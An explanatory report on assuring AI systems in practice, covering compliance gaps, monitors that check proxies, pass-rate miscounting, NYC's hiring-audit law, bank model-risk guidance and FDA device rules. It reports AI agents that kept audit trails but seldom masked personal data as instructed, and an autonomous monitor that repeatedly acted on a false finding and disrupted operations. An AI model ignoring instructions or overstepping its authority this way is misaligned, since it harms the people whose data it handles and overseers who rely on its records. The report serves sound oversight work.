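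Staff can also record a control as done when they haven't done it. Shin cites audits of surgical checklists that found a gap of 96.5 percentage points between claimed and actual compliance. Similarly, the AI agents in Shin's own experiments followed instructions to keep an audit trail 97% of the time, but instructions to mask personal data only 4% of the time. A firm that checked only whether the agents kept good records would have missed the masking failures. These were older models, but the experiment is a good reason to check both the log and the files that should have been masked.

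### Assessors who depend on the people they assess

An assessor can be formally independent and still depend on the assessed team for information, time or goodwill. The defence technology company QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports and sent a poorly briefed person to the most important handover meeting. It therefore relied largely on what BAE Systems chose to present.

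JPMorgan's model reviewers worked for the same bank as the traders, as second-line reviewers normally do. The task force found that the reviewers had done only limited testing against past results. It also saw some evidence that they had rushed because the investment office was over its limit and wanted the new model, and that rushing may have made them more willing to overlook the model's flaws.

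Hiring an outside assessor helps only if the assessor is good. *Mind the Gap*, a Stanford introduction to AI assurance, describes the accreditation criteria for AI auditors as still evolving, so a buyer can't yet rely on an auditor's credentials. A more useful test is to ask the assessor to mark each fact in the report that came from somewhere other than the assessed team. If there are hardly any, the assessor has mostly summarised what the team said.

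### Checks that measure a stand-in

In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) studied the software a healthcare practice uses for note-taking, scheduling and payroll. AI agents did most of the building and much of the checking. The woman in charge of it, whom they call the operator, had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built it alone. She couldn't realistically review the code line by line, so she relied on tests, monitors and reviewing agents.

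At the start of each session, the coding agent read a rulebook that included lessons from earlier sessions. The operator described a feature and approved a plan, and the agent wrote the code. The code had to pass automated tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the conversation. The operator then tried the feature in a private copy of the system and decided whether to release it. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question without showing them each other's answers. The coding agents had no access to live data. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the coding agent, so they may have shared some of its blind spots.

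Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator in June and August 2026 and went through six months of project records, including decision logs, incident records and lists of checks. They compared her account with the records where they could, and looked for incidents in which a check had given incomplete or misleading evidence.

They also compared the project's checks with 84 concerns from four outside sources that the project had not consulted when it built the checks. Three were well-known lists of software weaknesses, and the fourth was the US security rule for health data. The checks covered 69 of the 84 concerns, or 82%. This is a good result for an operator without training, although the lists are public and the AI models may have learned from them. But a concern counted as covered if a relevant check existed, and some of the project's checks turned out not to work, so the share of concerns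 with a working check may have been lower.

The backup monitors are the clearest example, because several of them checked whether intermediate steps had happened but not whether a usable backup existed. Such a monitor might confirm every night that a backup job had started, even if the resulting file was empty. The steps were a proxy that was easier to measure than the outcome. To check the outcome, someone has to restore a backup and open the files.

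In another incident, an audit stopped running without recording a failure. On a screen that shows only failures, a stopped audit looks the same as one that found no problems. The project needed a separate alarm for any audit that had not reported on time.

In the most serious incident, a monitor that could act on its own findings mistook a legitimate long-running task for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations. If the monitor could only have alerted the operator, the mistake would have wasted a few minutes of her time. Firms should therefore give an automated check less power to act than its accuracy seems to justify, at least until they know how often it is wrong. They could, for example, allow it one repair attempt and require a person's approval for any more.

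The study covers one operator and one platform, and the operator helped create both the software and the checks, which may have made the account too favourable. Ferris and Bonilla give no failure rates, and they don't claim that her way of working reduced defects or that the platform was secure or complied with the law. The incidents do prove that such failures happen in real healthcare software. The problem behind them was observability, which is not specific to this project. The operator could see whether a page worked, but not whether the previous night's backup had worked.

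### Missing results that drop out of the total

One of the project's reports calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result. Suppose 100 checks are due, 80 run, and 76 pass:

reported pass rate = passed / run = 76 / 80 = 95%

established pass rate = passed / due = 76 / 100 = 76%

The 20 missing checks might all have passed or all have failed, so the true rate could be anywhere from 76% to 96%. The report gives a figure near the top of that range, and managers have no way of knowing the range exists.

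This way of counting also raises the pass rate when failing checks crash. If the four failing checks crash before they can report, only 76 checks report a result and all 76 pass, so the pass rate rises to 100% even though nobody has repaired anything. This is quite likely in practice, because a fault that damages a system often damages the software that checks it.

A report should therefore give the number of tests due, run and passed, and count a missing result as a failure until someone explains it. The number due has to come from a list kept separately from the results. A lender makes the same mistake with human reviews if its model proposed 100 refusals and it reports only on the 80 reviews it has on file.

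### A rule that lets the firm decide whether it applies

New York City's hiring law shows how a requirement can produce little paperwork and even less information. *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates to have an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the tool.

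The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.70. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits measure only this type of bias, and only for race and gender. They don't cover age, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could still get perfect ratios.

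*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if the employer discloses the omission. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, identify problems with the data, the metrics and the range of groups covered. They work for an auditing company that sells a compliance tool, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but also more experience of these audits than most critics.

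The larger problem is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors. An employer whose recruiters consider a score alongside a CV and an interview can conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool, and doesn't have to tell anyone.

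In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black found audit results from only five companies in September 2023. *Null Compliance* later checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. It uses the term "null compliance" because outsiders couldn't tell what a missing audit meant. The employer might be breaking the law, might have decided that its tool wasn't covered, or might not use such a tool. Some employers gave up their tools because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

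In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, up to June 2025. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints. The agency had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

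DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the agency's response as a promise to do better. But the city has a similar problem with its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (September 2026) covered a further Comptroller audit, which criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A spokesperson replied that the city's annual report in March had listed a record number of tools. The higher count may be progress, but it doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out.

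Under many rules, firms first decide for themselves whether a tool is covered, because no regulator can examine every piece of software. But a regulator can require firms to record why they think a tool isn't covered, then check a sample of those reasons. A bank or hospital can do the same internally with systems its staff have classified as "not AI" or "low risk".

### Testing whether the controls work

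Each of these failures can go undetected in another document review, so an assessor needs evidence from the controls in operation. Gomez and colleagues see the ability to test whether controls function in live use as the main advantage of auditing the systems around a model. An assessor can do this in three ways that take fairly few resources.

#### Sampling

Suppose a lender's model proposes 4,000 refusals a year, and the lender requires a loan officer to review each one. An assessor picks 25 at random from all the proposed refusals, including any with no recorded review, and checks for evidence that an officer reviewed them. If officers skip 10% of reviews, the sample has about a 93% chance of including a skipped one, but if they skip 2%, the chance is only about 40%. The check also shows only that officers did something, so an officer who clicks "agree" on all 25 cases without reading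 them will pass.

#### Asking what the control has stopped

The assessor can ask the lender for the last few cases in which an officer overturned a proposed refusal. The question takes a minute to ask, and the answer is often more informative than the written procedure. If the model is wrong about 3% of the time, its 4,000 proposals include about 120 mistakes. If the officers overturned no refusals all year, either they missed all of those mistakes or the model is much better than anyone thought. By contrast, many outcomes changed after human review in the Texas part of Medicare's WISeR pilot, which is some evidence that the review had an effect.

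The question works badly for rare dangers. A cap on radiation doses may never have stopped anything because nobody has ordered a dangerous dose, but it would be foolish to remove it for that reason. A firm also tends to offer its best story, and one good catch is little evidence of what happened with the other 119 mistakes. It is better to ask for the number of interventions and the number of opportunities to intervene.

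#### Planting known faults

The most direct test is to insert faults on purpose and count how many the control catches. Ferris and Bonilla's operator did this with her software tests, explaining, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She arranged for the failures the tests were meant to catch to be recreated, and confirmed that the tests then failed. Shin similarly planted errors in files, because an agent that had really read the files should find them.

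Suppose the lender adds 50 clearly wrong refusals to a copy of its review queue, and officers catch 40. The estimated catch rate is 80%, although with only 50 cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 66% and 90%. If officers caught 120 real mistakes over the year, the lender can estimate that there were probably about 150 in total, and that about 30 customers received a wrong refusal.

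This estimate assumes that real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones, but they are often harder. People who invent faults tend to make them obvious, and staff who know about the exercise will pay more attention than usual. Faults copied from past incidents are more realistic. An assessor can also mix them into ordinary work without telling staff when, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

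Planting faults in live work has its own risks. If a hospital puts a false diagnosis into a real patient's record and the staff miss it, the hospital must be sure to remove it before anyone treats the patient. Planting faults in a copy of the system is safer, but people may behave differently there.

An engineer can check for silent failures by switching off a monitor in a test copy of the system and timing how long it takes anyone to notice. If nobody has noticed after a week, the firm should assume that the live monitor could also be down for a week without anyone noticing.

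### Assurance cases

These tests produce separate pieces of evidence, and someone still has to work out whether they together support the firm's claim about the system. An assurance case is a structured argument that links such a claim to its evidence. A safety case is an assurance case about safety.

For example, the bank that uses the fee agent from earlier sections wants to claim that no customer gets more than $50 back without a supervisor's approval.

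| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The payment software rejects any refund over $50 that lacks an approval | 200 attempts in a test copy, all rejected | A software update since the test |
| The agent has no other way to pay a customer | The list of the agent's permissions | A "goodwill credit" that the list files under another heading |
| Only supervisors can give approvals | Attempts to approve a refund from other accounts, all rejected | Supervisors who share their passwords |

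These three claims don't prove the main one. A customer with three $40 overdraft fees could get three separate refunds, each below the limit, and receive $120 without a supervisor's approval, even if all three claims were true. The bank has to add a fourth claim, that the software applies the limit to a customer's total, and then test it. Reviewers could easily miss this gap if the same evidence were spread over a long test report and a permissions file, because nobody would have written down the reasoning that connects the two.

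An assurance case can also become a paperwork exercise, as the Nimrod's did. Haddon-Cave's speech describes several ways this happens. Consultants write the case in an office, far from the people who operate the equipment. Writers assume the system is safe and collect support for that conclusion instead of looking for ways it could be dangerous. Haddon-Cave had also seen arguments drawn as charts that were yards long, and he warned of "false comfort in complexity".

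The speech also draws on Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who observed that a safety case needs one person to develop it and another with the skill to challenge its assumptions. Too often, firms lack the second person. In the refund example, the bank needs someone who will try to get $120 out of the agent, not just proofread the safety case.

Auditors may miss flaws in a safety case. At the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector complained that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

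Haddon-Cave recommended calling the documents "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the organisation that runs the equipment write them with its operators and maintainers. He drew on inquiries into failures and didn't compare accident rates between organisations with and without good cases, so it is hard to say how much his recommendations would help. They have had some influence, though. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, includes an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings in its guidance for inspectors.

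### The case for documentation

Several of these failures also show why documents are useful. The Nimrod file listed the hazard that destroyed XV230 and marked it as open and unclassified. JPMorgan's approval document recorded that the spreadsheet process was error-prone. In both cases, the people who should have acted on the warning didn't read it or didn't follow it up. Without the documents, it would have been harder to find the warnings and identify the people responsible for ignoring them.

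Documents also make the other checks possible. To sample a control, an assessor needs a description of what it should do and a list of the occasions when someone should have applied it. Ferris and Bonilla could reconstruct the silent audit and the faulty pass rate partly because the project had kept incident records. In New York, the lack of published information made violations hard to find. Hospitals may face a similar lack of information once HTI-5 ends the duty to supply model cards.

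Haddon-Cave had more reason than most to distrust safety cases, but he still called them "invaluable" when people use them properly. He objected to documents that nobody used, and proposed shorter ones that more people would read, which would also suit most AI files. In an afternoon, a reader of the Nimrod safety case could have skipped most of it, listed the hazards marked "open", and asked who would close each one before the next flight.

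## How finance assures AI

US banks check most of their predictive AI through model risk management. They identify the models they rely on, test whether those models work, and limit the damage when they don't. For 15 years the main guidance was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in 2011. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how much different losses would coincide, and too few people had the independence to challenge the models.

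On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, and the OCC sent it to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps most of the old method but puts much less pressure on banks to follow it.

### Which models matter

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. The exclusion depends on the calculation, so JPMorgan's 2012 value-at-risk model would count even though staff ran it in spreadsheets.

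Fixed rules are harder to classify. A lender might automatically refuse anyone who has been in a job for less than six months. That rule may be a model if an analyst derived the cutoff from a statistical study of past defaults, but not if a manager picked it because it sounded sensible. The rule affects rejected applicants the same way however the cutoff was chosen, so a bank would be wise to test it in either case.

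Banks then decide how much attention each model deserves. The guidance calls this materiality and bases it on exposure (how much business depends on the model's output) and purpose (what the bank uses it for). Separately, a model has inherent risk, which rises with its complexity, its assumptions and any weaknesses in its data. For an invented bank, the results might look like this:

| Model | Exposure | Purpose | Inherent risk | Reasonable oversight |
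|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default model for mortgages | $8 billion of loans | Decides who gets a loan and at what price | Medium | Full validation before use, frequent monitoring |
| Capital model for a small trading desk | $50 million of positions | Meets a regulatory requirement | High, with many assumptions | Full validation despite the small sum |
| Forecast of visitors to branches | None directly | Helps managers plan shifts | Low | An inventory entry and an occasional check |

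A firm may only need to identify an immaterial model and watch for conditions that would make it material. For example, a bank might try out a new lending model on $2 million of loans and decide in advance to start full validation at $20 million. Without such a trigger, a pilot can grow into a main product while the inventory still lists it as an experiment.

Banks also need to consider their models together. If the same credit bureau's data feed the models for approving loans, setting credit limits and detecting fraud, one error at the bureau can affect all three. Validators who review each model separately might all assume the bureau's data are reliable.

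Materiality ratings can miss harm to customers, because the new guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. SR 11-7 covered adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation. A model that wrongly refuses 300 creditworthy people a small loan costs the bank very little, so it could rank as immaterial even though the refusals matter a great deal to those people. A bank that wants its assurance to cover such harm has to add it to its own definition.

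### How a bank validates a model

A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the need is urgent, the guidance allows the bank to use the model earlier, as long as it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers extra controls. For example, a lender could cap the total value of loans the model may approve until validation is finished.

The validators first check conceptual soundness, which is whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense. For a traditional scorecard, they can examine the theory behind each input. This is often impractical for a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs, so the guidance suggests measuring how the model uses its inputs or comparing it with other models. Suppose the validators build a simple model with six inputs and run both models on 10,000 past applications. If the two disagree about 400 applicants,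 the validators can read a sample of those files. They might find that most of the 400 had recently moved house, and then ask whether people who move are more or less likely to repay, or whether the bank loses part of their credit history when their address changes.

The next step is outcomes analysis, for which the bank should set its tolerance in advance. Suppose the model predicts 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers, the bank has decided to accept up to 240, and 290 people default. The quickest response is an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output. Multiplying every predicted risk by 1.45 (290/200) would correct the total. But if all the extra defaults came from self-employed borrowers, the overlay would overstate everyone else's risk and still understate theirs. The bank would then need to rebuild the model, and someone would also have to validate the overlay used in the meantime.

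After launch, the bank watches for changes in products, customers or markets, using the monitoring techniques from the section on predictive models.

All this work depends on effective challenge, which SR 26-2 defines partly by whether the experts' criticism leads to appropriate changes. The agencies also consider a validation's rigour more important than where the validators sit in the organisation. This is sensible for a smaller bank, which might borrow a capable analyst from another team instead of creating a department. But it also gives banks an excuse to leave validators under the managers who want the model approved, although the guidance lists misaligned incentives between reporting lines as a conflict to watch for.

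Banks buy many of their models, and the agencies expect them to validate these too, using their own staff or outsiders. A purchased model the bank has customised needs extra attention because the vendor's test results describe the original version. If the bank has changed the weight given to income, for example, it should record why and test the effect. The rules on suppliers may soon change. In November, the three agencies and the credit union regulator extended the comment period on proposed guidance about third-party risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

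### What changed in April 2026

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | Each model at least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Inventory | Models in use, in development or recently retired | Models in use or in development |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it | "Adequate" to support risk management |
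| Generative systems and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Force | A long list of things banks "should" do | No enforceable standards |

Some of the older wording is still worth following. If a bank removes retired models from its inventory, it will struggle to investigate when a customer disputes a refusal made by a model it retired last year. A bank could also easily test its documentation against the old standard by giving the file to an analyst who had never seen the model and asking how it worked.

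The guidance may still be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion line if the bank has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. For example, it might be relevant to a $5 billion bank that issues loans nationwide through several apps. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance doesn't require ordinary community banks to validate their models every year.

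The change in the guidance's force is larger. The agencies say that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they add that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices resulting from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't criticise a bank simply for having an incomplete model inventory. If the bank can't tell which model sets its reserves against bad loans, the examiner could argue that this is unsafe, but that is harder to establish, especially before something has gone wrong.

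Other recent policies have also made it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap these policies because they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-related risks.

Large banks probably won't dismantle what they built under SR 11-7, because they still need working models and already employ the validators. The effect is more likely to show up in budgets, since a head of validation who asks for more staff can no longer argue that the regulator expects it.

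### The gap for generative systems and agents

SR 26-2 excludes generative systems and agents, and the agencies told banks to use their general risk management to choose suitable controls for these. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI model.

The two kinds can be hard to separate in practice. Suppose a lender uses a language model to read applicants' bank statements and pass their income to a conventional default model. Only the default model is in scope. But if the language model misreads $52,000 as $5,200, the default model will reject a good borrower. Because SR 26-2 counts poor inputs as part of a model's risk, a validator has good reason to test the language model anyway.

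The agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative systems and agents. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

#### Useful flexibility or a missing framework

The OCC (2026) presented the April guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and fit examinations to each bank's risks. According to American Banker, the American Bankers Association welcomed the room the guidance left for responsible innovation. Although critical overall, the American Banker article accepts that SR 11-7 suited statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful projects. Outcomes analysis, for example, doesn't suit a chatbot's free-text replies.

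The article criticizes the agencies for removing a framework without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. Agents may work in chains, with each agent's output feeding the next, so an error can spread before anyone sees it and no single owner is clearly responsible. SR 26-2's advice on dependencies among models would fit this problem well, but it doesn't apply to agents.

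Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that definitive guidance may be impractical while the technology is changing so fast, but argues that banks must still face the risks. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, with state attorneys general, who want Congress to do the opposite. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, takes a middle position and argues that examiners can use tools they already have.

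The critics have the better case on agents. Detailed rules would have gone out of date quickly, but the agencies could have applied a few durable principles to every system, such as requiring a named owner, a test before use and a reviewer who can block a launch. These make as much sense for an agent as for a scorecard. Nobody has yet compared failures at banks before and after April, so nobody knows whether the exclusion has led to worse controls.

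### What examiners ask

Examiners started asking banks about AI without waiting for a new framework. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun raising it in routine examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that, by October, three US regulators were asking about the most advanced models. The regulators asked whether banks used technology developed in China or agents in cyber defence, and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. These questions are mostly about security and control, whereas traditional model validation is mainly about accuracy.

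#### The state supervisors' guide

In September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state regulators, published a guide for examiners. It contains questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most of those banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so the guide may well influence them more than SR 26-2. PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes the guide as the start of an effort to define AI oversight at financial technology companies as well as banks.

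A list of questions and documents helps an examiner who knows little about AI and lets a small bank prepare. But as the previous section described, a bank may assemble the documents and do nothing more. Examiners can reduce that risk by choosing one system on the list and asking to see it handle a case.

#### The OCC's framework

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners, intended mainly for generative systems and agents. Following an executive order, the OCC calls AI "super intelligence", but the term covers the same technologies as before. The framework has 16 components grouped into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The assurance pillar covers evidence that controls continue to work effectively, which this report calls operating effectiveness.

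The main principle of the OCC's newer framework is that controls should get stricter as the potential consequences of a failure increase. The OCC suggests classifying a use by those consequences, the system's authority to act and the degree of human supervision, more than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. SR 26-2's definition of a model would probably exclude that agent, so the newer framework can cover risks that the model guidance does not.

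Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the controls a bank may use for AI agents. Before launch, the bank may record what an agent is for, what it must not do, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. For more autonomous uses, it may also test whether it can detect a failure, stop the agent and carry on the work by other means.

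The framework distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves each action before it happens, and a human on the loop, who watches and can step in. The choice depends partly on volume. The fee agent from earlier sections receives 20,000 requests a month. Reviewing each one for three minutes would take 1,000 hours a month, or about seven full-time staff. The bank would do better to have people approve the larger refunds and watch the rest, provided the person watching can stop the agent in time.

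The OCC wrote the framework for bank examiners, not as a standard for banks. It sets no expectations, and banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks also don't need a separate appetite for AI risk. They will probably still study the framework closely, because banks typically stick closely to such guidance even though it isn't binding (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*).

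For an assessor, the framework's main weakness is that it lists topics but gives few criteria. An examiner can ask whether a bank tested its agent, but has no agreed failure rate to compare the result with. Banks still have to set those limits themselves, so an examiner might usefully start by asking what limit the bank chose, why, and what happened the last time the agent exceeded it.

### Lending law and the reasons for a refusal

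Some tests of credit models are backed by law, whatever the status of the model guidance. Federal law bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex, and requires them to give refused applicants the specific reasons. In April, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance, but this didn't change the law.

A bank has a duty to give applicants its reasons for refusing them credit. With a simple scorecard, the reasons are easy to find. If an applicant got 12 of 40 possible points for existing debt and 25 of 30 for credit history, debt was the bigger problem. In a complex model the inputs interact, so software has to estimate how much each one lowered the score, and different methods can give different answers. The bank should therefore test the reasons as well as the score. It can take a sample of refusals, change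 the input named in each letter to a typical value, and run the model again. If the score hardly moves, the letter probably gave the wrong reason. Validators should look at the score and not just the decision, because an applicant with two serious problems would still be refused after fixing one.

This is also a good reason to keep language models out of the final credit decision, since the lender would otherwise be presenting the model's unreliable explanation of its decision to the customer as fact.

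Fair-lending tests compare approvals and prices between groups, like the subgroup comparisons described earlier. Mortgage lenders collect applicants' race, but federal rules generally forbid asking for it on most other loans, so testers estimate it from surnames and neighbourhoods. Errors in these estimates can hide a real gap or exaggerate one, so the test report should state how the testers assigned people to groups. The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest shows that a state may pursue a lender over the inputs to its models and its lack of fair-lending tests.

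### The Treasury-backed framework

Banks that want more detail than regulators provide can use the *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US Treasury backs. Each of its 230 control objectives describes something a firm's controls should achieve. Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* describes a public-private group that the Treasury formed with a committee of financial regulators, and that produced AI resources for the industry. These include a lexicon meant to prevent misunderstandings between executives and technical staff. The lexicon is also for examiners, some of whom are still learning about AI.

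In February, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler predicted in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that examiners would structure their work around the 230 objectives, as they already do with standards for information security. It expected them to ask where each control is, who owns it and what evidence shows that it works, and not to accept a written description alone. The firm advises companies on these matters, so it has a business reason to expect demanding examinations. The OCC has since published a different structure with 16 components and no binding requirements, which makes a strict check against all 230 objectives less likely at national banks.

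The questions are good, but a bank with two people working on AI risk could easily spend the year filling in a spreadsheet for all 230 objectives. It would get more from choosing the ten controls that protect its riskiest system and testing whether they work.

### Britain and the international proposals

Britain defines models more broadly than the United States does. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Its five principles would be largely familiar to an American validator. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the risk from models that fall short.

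SS1/23 differs from the US guidance in scope and accountability. It allows a model's output to be qualitative, while the US definition requires quantitative estimates. A system that reads complaint letters and labels them "urgent" or "routine" could therefore be a model under SS1/23 but not under the US definition. SS1/23 has no general exclusion for generative AI, and it asks firms to consider similar controls for important rule-based methods that don't meet its definition of a model. It also expects a bank to make a named senior manager responsible for overall model risk. However, it was written mainly for banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so many smaller British lenders fall outside it.

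The EU's AI Act contains legal duties for AI that scores people's credit. Supervisors at the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious AI-related disruption, according to Anand and colleagues. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, proposed 12 sound practices for AI in finance. Its recommendations are not legally binding, so their effect depends on what national regulators do with them.

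The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British financial firms treat their customers, runs a live testing scheme for AI. Firms that are ready to launch an AI system try it on real customers with support from the regulator. The first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Firms learn about the regulator's concerns early, and the FCA sees how the systems behave in use, which it could not learn from reviewing documents.

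Live testing can't replace supervision of firms outside the scheme. Participating firms volunteer and the FCA selects them, so they are probably better prepared than average, and they know the regulator is watching. If the FCA published the failures these firms found and the tests that exposed them, a lender outside the scheme could run the same tests on its own system.

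## How healthcare assures AI

In the United States, the FDA normally reviews AI software that counts as a medical device before a company can sell it. Hospitals can use other AI software without any federal agency having reviewed it, and have to do most of the checking themselves. The FDA may review one tool but not a similar one. In April 2024, it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. By then, hundreds of hospitals had used Epic's sepsis model for years without FDA review.

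### Where the device boundary runs

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 narrowed that definition to exclude software for running a healthcare facility, keeping patient records, or encouraging a healthy lifestyle without reference to a disease.

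The Act also took out some clinical decision support, on several conditions. The software can't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. Its recommendations have to go to a health professional, not a patient, and the professional has to be able to review the reasons for them independently. These invented examples show roughly where the line falls:

| Software | Likely status | Reason |
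|---|---|---|
| Fills cancelled appointments from a waiting list | Not a device | Administrative |
| Lists treatment options for a doctor, with the guideline behind each | Not a device | The doctor can check the reasons |
| Marks possible bleeding on a brain scan | Device | Analyses an image |
| Tells patients how much insulin to take | Device | Advises patients, not professionals |

In January 2026, the FDA loosened its policy on decision support software. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor a single recommendation rather than several options generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Because this is a decision not to enforce the law, later FDA leaders could reverse it without Congress.

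The second change concerns wellness products. In July 2025, the FDA warned Whoop, which makes fitness bands, that its blood-pressure feature was an unauthorised device. The 2026 guidance allows some wearables to estimate measures such as blood pressure without review, if the maker offers the figures only for general wellness and doesn't claim to diagnose or manage a disease. A band could qualify if it shows how blood pressure varies with sleep, but not if it recommends changing a prescription.

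Whether software counts as a medical device depends more on its purpose than on how much harm it could do. Software that summarises a patient's chart may be exempt from device review as record-keeping, but if it leaves out a penicillin allergy, the patient could die. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that software is low risk because it isn't classed as a device. Vendors can also misjudge whether their product is a device. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, tells companies to look again at documentation and administrative tools that also generate clinical content.

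### Routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what evidence a maker has to provide.

| Route | Typical device | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Moderate risk, similar to one already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device in intended use, technology and performance |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on the market | Reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, with controls suited to its risks |
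| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence |

Over 96% of AI devices have come through the 510(k) route, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to an earlier one, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA confirms that an AI device can be equivalent to one without AI if, among other things, it has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

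Suppose a company wants to sell software that marks possible nodules on chest scans. It picks a similar product on the market and runs its own software on, say, 1,000 old scans that radiologists have already read. If its software finds about as many nodules as the earlier product, with about as many false marks, the company has a good case for clearance. The comparison is quick and fairly cheap, but it doesn't show that radiologists who use the software find more cancers. And if the earlier product had only weak evidence behind it, the case for the new one can be weak too.

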